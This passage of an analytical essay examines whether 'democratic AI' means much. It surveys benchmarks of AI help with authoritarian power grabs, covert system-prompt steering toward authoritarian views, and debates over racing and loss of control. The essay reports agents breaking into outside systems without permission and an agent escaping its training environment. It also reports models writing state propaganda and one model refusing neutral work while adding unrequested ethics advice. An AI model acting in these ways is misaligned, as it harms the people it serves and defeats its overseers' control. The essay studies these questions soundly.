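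Newer models have the same tendency. All nine in the team's *Model Audit*, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, answered more favourably about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese. Where a model was built still matters. The team's *Cross-Model Audit* compared different models' answers in the same language and ranked the models from these head-to-head comparisons. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China in both languages.

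Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. Bladon and Bent (2026) argue in *It's the humans, not the data* that geopolitical bias originates in post-training, when a developer turns a model that predicts text into an assistant, and that the language of the prompt then amplifies it. If they are right, a company in a democracy has considerable control over its model's slant. But if the main cause is state media in the training data, a foreign government can influence an American model without the company's knowledge. Both could contribute, since a developer can reinforce or reduce bias that a model picked up earlier.

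### Which requests models help with

If "democratic values" refers to how a model behaves, whether it helps someone gain power is a more direct test than the opinions it expresses. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 American and 12 Chinese models on 576 English requests for help with shifting power. Some users wanted to gain power without taking it from anyone, some wanted someone else to lose power, and some wanted to take another party's power for themselves, whether that party was one person or a whole society. None of the requests specified illegal means or named a country.

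On average, the models refused:

- 3.1% of requests to gain power
- 14.5% of requests to remove someone else's power
- 23.6% of requests to take it for the user.

All 24 models followed this order. The last figure is also six points higher than the other two combined, which suggests that the models respond to something about taking power beyond its two parts. They refused more often when more people stood to lose, turning down 13.8% of requests to take power from an individual and 41.3% of requests to take it from a society.

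The Chinese models refused more of these requests than the American models did. The odds ratio was 2.32, so if an American model refused 10% of requests, a comparable Chinese model would refuse about 20%. Individual models varied so much that this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.067).

Martorell and colleagues also sent the models control requests, such as for dark fiction or an account of how a scam works, which models often refuse even though they shift nobody's power. The ratio of Chinese to American refusals was 1.93 times as large for power requests as for the controls, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.017). Some of the Chinese models' extra reluctance therefore seems specific to power. The researchers did not adjust this p-value for their other comparisons, so the result needs replication. It does fit Liu and colleagues' table, in which the Chinese models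 refused over a quarter of lawful political requests set in an invented place and the American models refused almost none.

Martorell and colleagues expected models to favour their developer's side in the rivalry between the United States and China, and tested this by giving the user and the target different nationalities. Overall, models refused slightly less often when asked to help remove power from the American side than from the Chinese side, with refusal rates differing by at most 1.7 points. Both American and Chinese models showed this pattern. The models answered single messages with their reasoning switched off, and reasoning lowered refusals in a preliminary check, so the rates may differ in ordinary use.

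#### Openly authoritarian requests

Most of those requests would be acceptable in a democracy, where people regularly compete for promotions and elections. In *The Dictatorship Eval*, the political scientist Andrew Hall (2026) tested requests that are much harder to defend. He gave five models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarian governments, including surveillance and disinformation, and some in which a company abuses its power. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80%.

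In a scenario close to the protest-list case, Hall asked GPT-5.4 to build a system that would disrupt protests and identify their organisers by facial recognition, and it declined. DeepSeek, by contrast, designed a "Civic Responsibility Score" that rewarded citizens for sharing government content and penalised them for joining unauthorised protests.

These results seem to fit the holder reading better, since DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, did worst. But one model can't represent a country, and Grok, an American model, was closer to DeepSeek than to Claude. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports that in a later round of 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91% of requests and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick refused none.

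The differences between models nearly disappeared when Hall gave them routine programming tasks in which only the surrounding code showed that the software was for something like tracking dissidents. All five complied almost every time. GPT-5.4 fixed a bug in a social credit database without asking what the database was for. A government that wants a tool for finding protest organisers could therefore get most of it from an American model by asking for one piece at a time. AI judges scored the answers, and Hall had not yet checked a sample against human ratings.

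Quelle and colleagues also found that models from democracies were both the least and the most likely to spread state propaganda. In their main test, they asked 17 models to write posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media, and excluded from the scores any claim that a fact-check had rated true. Anthropic's models spread the claims in 9% to 13% of their responses, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in 44% to 54%. DeepSeek's models did so in 62% to 67%, about the same as Google's Gemini models and Meta's Llama. Three small models from Mistral, a French company, had the highest rates, at 88% to 91%, and often made the propaganda worse by inventing details.

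Claude Haiku 4.5 spread the fewest state claims on this test, but it also complied with only 70% of requests for posts about neutral facts, partly because it added unrequested advice about journalism ethics.

### Why the results differ

Censorship, general attitudes and help with gaining power are separate things, and a model can do well on one and badly on another. DeepSeek V3.2 complied with nearly 80% of Hall's direct requests, though it had the second-lowest rate of authoritarian answers in the questionnaires (16.7%) and would have seemed one of the safest models for democracy on that measure alone.

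Refusals are also hard to interpret without knowing who is asking. Refusing to help a citizen organise a lawful petition restricts political participation, while refusing to help an official identify the petition's organisers protects it, but a refusal rate counts both the same way. A high rate is bad for democracy in Liu and colleagues' main experiment, which used requests from citizens, but good in Hall's scenarios, where the requests mostly came from people abusing power. In PowerBench it could be either, since taking power from a dominant company may benefit its competitors' customers or a new monopolist.

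A Chinese company has strong reasons to stop its models from helping people organise, because its government punishes companies that allow it. The company has no similar reason to stop them from designing a social credit system. Chinese models can therefore appear too restrictive in one study and DeepSeek too compliant in another.

In most of these tests, a model's developer mattered at least as much as its country of origin. American models ranged from complete resistance to complete compliance with requests like Hall's, and no law required them to do either. Companies can also change the results quickly. Free Systems, Hall's newsletter, reports that Anthropic now uses the Dictatorship Eval to train and evaluate Claude, under the name "Undermining liberal democracy". That is probably good for Claude's behaviour, but it makes Claude's later scores less informative, because a model may do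 better on scenarios it has trained on than on new ones. Hall wants to keep future scenarios secret for this reason.

### What a system prompt can change

All the comparisons so far describe models as their developers supply them. Organisations that build a service on a model usually add a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before any user's message. Users normally can't see these instructions.

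Einwiller and colleagues tested how far a hostile operator could push models toward authoritarian views. They used a system prompt to instruct each of their 17 models to promote such views secretly, then repeated the questions. Agreement with authoritarian statements rose in 15 of the 17 models. Most went from disagreeing on average to agreeing, and Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 changed the most. The effect was also very large in the realistic writing tasks, which matter more because they resemble what people ask for.

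The two exceptions were Claude Haiku 4.5, an American model that refused outright, and YandexGPT 5, a Russian model whose answers did not change significantly. Origin therefore did not predict resistance to steering either. The researchers do not know why YandexGPT was unaffected. GPT-5 Mini was among the 15 models whose answers changed, even though OpenAI prohibits large-scale manipulation in every deployment.

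The attack needs no technical skill or access to the model's parameters. However, many of the models were small or inexpensive versions, and larger ones might resist it better. And although the prompt changed what the models wrote, this does not show that it would make them carry out a purge or compile a list of dissidents.

Even so, the result is a serious problem for the holder reading, which requires democracies to control AI as well as develop it. A system prompt gives much of the control to whoever operates the model. If a ministry in an autocracy runs an American model with its own instructions, the model's answers may serve the ministry even though the model was developed in a democracy. An American supplier that hosts the model can set conditions, watch for abuse and cut the customer off. It can do none of this once a customer has downloaded an open-weight model, the kind the Action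 Plan promotes for use in other countries. The customer can also retrain that model to remove its refusals.

Supporters of the holder reading can reply that a model's origin determines which government can pressure its developer, whose courts can hear a complaint, and who decides what the next version will be like. A country that depends on Chinese models may find that they become more restrictive after a decision in Beijing. These are sound reasons to care where models come from, and no test of present behaviour can refute them. But they are reasons to want influence over a model, and a government with that influence may use it badly. The Pentagon, for instance, used its position as a customer to ask OpenAI for a model that refuses less. Hall thinks powerful officials and the heads of AI companies will always be able to bypass a model's guardrails, and so wants rules outside the model to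 restrain them.

Steering could also make some Chinese models more acceptable to democracies. An agency could download GLM 5.2, which censors little about China in English, and give it the agency's own instructions. Whether this would work for a model like DeepSeek depends on where the censorship is. The download includes any restrictions trained into the parameters but not a filter on the company's servers, and Liu and colleagues could not tell the two apart.

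In either case, a buyer learns little from the developer's nationality about how the finished system will behave. Einwiller and colleagues recommend that future audits cover the whole system, including the instructions users cannot see. For a police force, auditors would test the model with the force's own system prompt, which might identify every user as an authorised officer, and ask it who organised last month's protests.

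## Whether the phrase addresses misalignment

A police force that runs a model under its own system prompt takes some control away from the developer, but people still decide what the model is for. A misaligned system acts on aims that neither the developer nor the operator wanted. Those who use "democratic AI" in the holder sense want democracies to have the most capable systems first, but they say much less about whether a democracy could control such a system.

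### The objection

Tegmark (2024) raised this objection in October 2024, the same month that Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would build AI quickly. In *The Hopium Wars*, he argued that the plan would start a "suicide race". Winning an ordinary arms race is better than losing it, but a suicide race is disastrous for both sides if either finishes it.

Tegmark reasons that if democracies scale up quickly, China will do the same, and both will cut corners on safety to win. He expects AGI to arrive before anyone knows how to align or control it. The winner would then have a system smarter than its own experts, who could not reliably correct it. Being a democracy would not help the winner, because elections and courts restrain people, and people would no longer be in charge.

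He gave two technical reasons for expecting control to come too late. He wrote that most alignment work trains language models "not to say bad things rather than not to want bad things", which could produce a model that hides its aims. He also predicted that the first AGI would be a hybrid, a language model connected to memory, code tools and other systems, and he thought research on controlling hybrids had barely begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan. He argued that a company with a secret plan should want to share it, because losing the race to a rival with a controlled AGI is better than losing to one with an uncontrolled AGI.

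The prediction about hybrids has held up, since today's AI agents are built this way. The challenge has also had some answers, including Google DeepMind's 2025 paper by Shah and colleagues. But such a plan can fail, and recent events suggest that control is still unreliable. In August 2026 the independent evaluator METR reported that OpenAI agents had worked together, without permission, to break into another company's systems. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* reports that Anthropic's models also broke into outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. Both companies are American, so the holder reading was satisfied in both cases.

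Tegmark points out that Amodei and others who favour the democratic coalition agree that smarter-than-human AI could take over. Unlike him, they expect to keep control of it, so the dispute is largely about how likely they are to succeed.

Their own argument makes that probability harder to defend. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks why a lead in AI should outweigh manufacturing, energy, alliances and other sources of national strength. If AI does become powerful enough to outweigh all of these, he adds, "why should we assume the United States will still control it?" The case for a democratic lead needs AI to be powerful enough to dominate rivals but still obedient to the people who built it. A system could be both, but supporters have to argue for its obedience separately.

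Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, doubts that there is a race to win. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he argues that there is little evidence that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and that American talk of a race could help create one.

In *CAIP Responds to Altman's AI Governance Op-Ed* (2024), Jason Green-Lowe, director of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, made a related complaint about Altman's July 2024 article. He agreed with Altman about cyber security and export controls but called the safety part of the agenda "vaporware". He wrote that Altman was "not calling for any immediate regulation", only for investments that would benefit Altman's business and for an international body at some distant date. Green-Lowe did not argue that models might escape control, and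 he mentioned bias and privacy alongside newer safety concerns. His complaint still applies to misalignment, because none of Altman's requests would have required a company to show that it could control a model before building it.

### What the official texts require

OpenAI's October 2024 values concerned harmful uses of AI. Its July 2026 principles for national-security work also require AI in these settings to be "reliable enough for the purpose" and "governable in practice". If officials are likely to defer to a system or fail to understand it, OpenAI says it should help design tools that make "deactivation practical and feasible". It also says it should not deploy powerful systems where no appropriate person or body can meaningfully oversee their use.

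These requirements apply to the system as well as the customer. A model that invents names to complete a list of suspects is not reliable enough for police work, whoever gave the order. However, OpenAI does not say how reliable a system must be or how to measure its reliability. An off switch helps only if someone sees a reason to use it, and an official who receives a list of plausible names may see none. The principles apply to partnerships with governments, but the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing, when no government customer was involved.

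NSM-25, Biden's October 2024 memorandum, came closer to addressing misalignment. It acknowledged that harm could occur "even without malicious intent" and set up a programme of model testing.

| Who was to test | What for | Timetable | Does it bear on misalignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Institute, in the Department of Commerce | Help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons; malicious behaviour carried out autonomously; automated development of other models with these abilities | At least two leading models within 180 days, before release | Partly |
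| National Security Agency | Cyber threats, in classified tests | Ability to test within 120 days | No, these tests concerned misuse |
| Department of Energy | Nuclear and radiological risks | First evaluations within 180 days | Hardly |
| Energy and Homeland Security departments, with the institute | Biological and chemical threats, in classified tests | A plan for future tests within 210 days | No, these threats were deliberate ones |

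The tests for autonomous behaviour covered what a model can do. A model that can run a cyberattack by itself might never do so unless someone tells it to. To find misalignment, testers would also have to learn what the model does when nobody has asked for an attack, or when it has reason to think nobody is watching. The White House did not explicitly ask for this, although it let the institute test for other risks. It also told the institute to write guidance for developers, and most of the listed topics concerned misuse, such as preventing "malicious or improper use".

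The institute's tests needed the developers' cooperation. The memorandum is also no longer in force, but its replacement, NSPM-11, requires systems to be controllable.

The White House listed safety in its sentence on respecting democratic values, and a broad reading of that sentence would cover misalignment. But the sentence is about how the government uses AI, and the testing programme is in a different part of the memorandum. In that part, the White House gave its own reason for wanting a lead, which was that American leadership lets like-minded countries "collectively mitigate the risks of AI misuse and accidents". It did not discuss whether competing for the lead might make accidents more likely.

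### A worked example of the trade-off

Hegseth did discuss it, in a way, when he wrote in January 2026 that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. Whether he is right depends on several quantities that people rarely state. A simple model shows how they interact:

value = c × [d × gD + (1 − d) × gA]

Here c is the chance that people keep control of advanced AI, and d is the chance that democracies lead in it. gD is the value of a future in which democracies lead and keep control, and gA is the value of one in which autocracies do. A future in which people lose control has a value of 0.

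The numbers in this example are invented for illustration. Controlled AI is worth 1 in democratic hands (gD) and 0.2 in autocratic hands (gA). A careful approach gives a 90% chance of control and a 60% chance that democracies lead. Racing raises the chance of a democratic lead to 80% but lowers the chance of control to 70%. The careful approach is worth 0.9 × (0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.612. The last column repeats the calculation assuming that an autocratic lead is worth nothing.

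| Approach | Chance of control (c) | Chance that democracies lead (d) | Value if gA = 0.2 | Value if gA = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.6 | **0.612** | 0.540 |
| Racing | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.588 | **0.560** |

The better choice differs between the two columns, although the chances are the same in both. Control multiplies everything in the brackets, so a fall from 0.9 to 0.7 cuts the value of every outcome by 22%. To make up for that, the better odds of a democratic lead have to raise the figure in brackets by about 29%. They raise it by only 24% if gA is 0.2 (from 0.68 to 0.84), but by 33% if gA is 0 (from 0.6 to 0.8).

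Racing and the careful approach are worth the same when gA is about 0.09. Given these probabilities, anyone who thinks life under an AI-equipped autocracy would be worth more than about a tenth of the democratic future should prefer the careful approach. Someone who thinks a permanent AI-run dictatorship would be worse than losing control should give gA a negative value, which makes racing clearly better. If gA is −0.5, for example, racing is worth 0.49 and the careful approach is worth 0.36.

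Two people can therefore agree on every technical forecast and still disagree about whether to race to AGI, because one of them fears permanent dictatorship more. This probably explains part of the disagreement between Amodei and Tegmark, though Tegmark would also say that anyone who races to AGI has far less than a 70% chance of controlling it.

The answer also depends on how rivals respond. If China reacts to the race by speeding up, as Tegmark predicts, and democracies end up no further ahead, the chance of control falls to 0.7 while the chance of a democratic lead stays at 0.6. Racing is then worth 0.476 if gA is 0.2 and 0.42 if gA is 0, which is worse than the careful approach in either column. If China instead races whatever the democracies do, holding back might give only a 75% chance of control and a 40% chance of a democratic lead. With gA at 0.2, that is worth 0.39, well below the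 0.588 from racing.

The model leaves out a lot, such as differences in how bad a loss of control could be. It also assumes that gaining a lead requires giving up some safety and that loss of control is equally likely whoever leads. Supporters of a democratic lead reject both assumptions.

### Whether a lead buys time for safety

One argument is that a lead and safety go together, because only a country that is well ahead of its rival can stop to fix a problem and still be ahead afterwards. If democracies first gain a lead and then use part of it for safety, they might end up with a 90% chance of control and a 70% chance of leading. That is worth 0.684 when gA is 0.2, more than either approach in the table.

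I find nothing wrong with the logic, but the argument holds only if the lead is long enough and the leader is willing to give up some of it to work on misalignment.

 Events in late 2026 offer some evidence on both.

Companies have shown some willingness to pause or delay training. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from its isolated training environment. OpenAI says the pause came "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to make them safer, according to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026).

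If the lead is two to seven months, a six-week delay would use up between a fifth and two-thirds of it. The leaders could delay once and stay ahead, but they couldn't delay before every new generation of models unless they kept regaining the time or China slowed down too.

OpenAI's "competitive cost" could also persist even if China were far behind, because a company's closest rivals may be other American companies, which can overtake it during a pause. The United States may then have months to spare that no single company feels able to use. A common rule would have to make the companies slow down together.

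#### Amodei's proposals

In June 2026, Amodei called for such a rule, which would make testing of advanced models mandatory. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) lists loss of control among the risks he wanted the tests to cover. He compared his proposed system to the Federal Aviation Administration's regulation of aircraft. Unlike the tests in NSM-25, the tests he proposed would not require a company's consent.

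In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation:

- companies must assess the risks of their models
- outsiders test the models and audit the companies
- independent evaluators work inside the companies, with access like an employee's
- speed limits prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors with little human involvement
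- government and industry pace the development of the most advanced AI.

The speed limit could mean waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. All five principles address misalignment more directly than anything in Amodei's 2024 plan for the coalition. An evaluator inside a company would have a reason to check whether a model fabricates results or evades monitoring, and might notice if it does.

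Amodei still argues for a democratic lead. He opposes a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he wants the United States to keep its export controls while it seeks an agreement with China on safety. In terms of the model, he hopes that slowing down will raise the chance of control and that denying China chips will protect the chance of a democratic lead. The two aims are compatible as long as the lead is longer than the delays. He concedes a tension, because a leading company can pull others towards safer practices but also speeds up the whole field.

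#### Altman and Brockman's proposal

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people" in *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

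Faisal quotes their reason, which is that even if AI were perfectly aligned, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". A system might share its developers' aims and still make decisions that nobody could check. The test for the first threshold should therefore be whether people can still monitor what a model does.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who proposed the measure, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Faisal notes that outsiders can't check OpenAI's published scores because the scores come from the company's internal code. Constantin adds that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the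 rules.

The proposal is still a weak commitment, but it clearly shifts the emphasis. In 2024 Altman saw "no third option" besides a democratic or an authoritarian lead in AI. He and Brockman now write that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, which is a third option, at least for that kind of AI. They also present the national interest in capable AI as only one of three perspectives on its development, alongside commercial and human ones. They want "people" and "humanity" to keep control, and their proposed limits would bind American companies as much as Chinese ones.

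Democracy becomes relevant again when someone has to set the limits. Axios reported that in July Altman wanted government to hold the tools for slowing AI development, so that democratic processes would govern their use. According to Faisal, the November post does not mention a role for government. If companies set the limits among themselves, the public will have no say in them, however well the limits prevent loss of control.

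### Whether open societies correct errors better

A country with a free press, independent researchers and employees who can speak out should discover a failing AI system sooner than a country that punishes bad news. This is a good argument, and events in 2026 partly support it. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed break-ins by their models, and an outside group investigated OpenAI's agents. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies publicly asked the US government to help build ways of slowing development. People in a one-party state would risk much more by doing the same.

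Still, some of this openness depended on the companies' goodwill, and military systems are much harder for outsiders to examine. Democracies can also be slow to correct mistakes. American courts took nine years to rule against the bulk collection of phone records, and the ruling worked because the people running the programme obeyed it. People could not correct an AI system this way if they could no longer shut it down.

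The model can include this argument if democracies and autocracies have different chances of control, cD and cA:

value = d × cD × gD + (1 − d) × cA × gA

In this example, gD is still 1 and gA is still 0.2, and democracies still have a 90% chance of control if everyone is careful and a 70% chance in a race. Racing lowers autocracies' chance by the same 20 points. Racing is then the better choice only if autocracies have less than a 30% chance of control even when everyone is careful, which would make democracies more than three times as likely to keep control. Better error correction is therefore a reason to prefer a democratic lead when that lead doesn't reduce safety, but the advantage has to be very large to justify a race.

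#### China's warnings

Evidence from China casts doubt on an advantage that large. On 16 November 2026 the Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that in an "intelligence explosion", a period of very rapid self-reinforcing progress, AI could develop goals that conflict with what people expect and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considers this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

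Beijing has also released a safety framework that says AI may show a self-accelerating trend, according to Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have prepared for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warn about. An authoritarian government can evidently recognise misalignment as a danger to itself. It has an obvious motive to do so, because a party that wants to control everything would not want AI systems outside its control.

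*Qiushi* recognised the danger but did not call for slowing down, and some readers take the essay as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. Chinese companies are also pursuing the kind of self-improvement that the essay warns about. The developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", jacquesthibs reports, and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". American companies similarly warn of a danger while working towards it.

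### Whether rivals would slow down together

The *Qiushi* essay matters more for how China would respond to restraint, the question that decided the worked example. A government that believes its own AI could threaten human survival has a selfish reason to be careful. Tegmark's alternative to the race relies on such reasons. He wants each country to adopt safety standards for AI, as it does for medicines and aircraft, without waiting for a treaty. Companies could sell any "tool AI", which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals, but they could not build or deploy AGI until they had shown with numbers that it was safe enough. Tegmark's benchmarks are jet engines, with a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour, and nuclear reactors, with a meltdown risk below 0.0001% per year. Once the United States and China had adopted such rules out of self-interest, both would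 gain by pressing other countries to follow.

The proposal avoids the need for trust at the start, but it defines "tool AI" as AI that people can control, so regulators would still have to find out whether people can control a given system. Nobody yet knows how to calculate a failure rate for an AI agent the way engineers do for a jet engine. A strict regulator would have to block many systems, possibly including agents that companies already sell, and a government that doubted its rival was being strict would be tempted to relax its own rules.

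The evidence is mixed on whether the two governments will cooperate on AI safety. In his September plan for slowing down AI, Amodei also asked Washington not to sell advanced chips or chip-making equipment to China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry rejected the plan. The request, meant to preserve a democratic lead, thus made it harder to agree on safety. Yet on 20 November Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI, though jacquesthibs found little detail in China's record of the meeting. Amodei also credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

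The contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI can mislead when the question is whether to share methods of control. A Chinese system that escaped control could harm Americans too, so the United States has a reason to want Chinese developers to control their models. American laboratories therefore have a reason to publish their best methods for monitoring and aligning models, even where they keep the models secret. But better alignment would also give an autocracy more obedient AI soldiers and censors. Supporters of a democratic lead would have to decide whether they fear that more than AI that nobody controls. In the model, helping an autocracy keep control adds value if gA is positive and destroys it if gA is negative.
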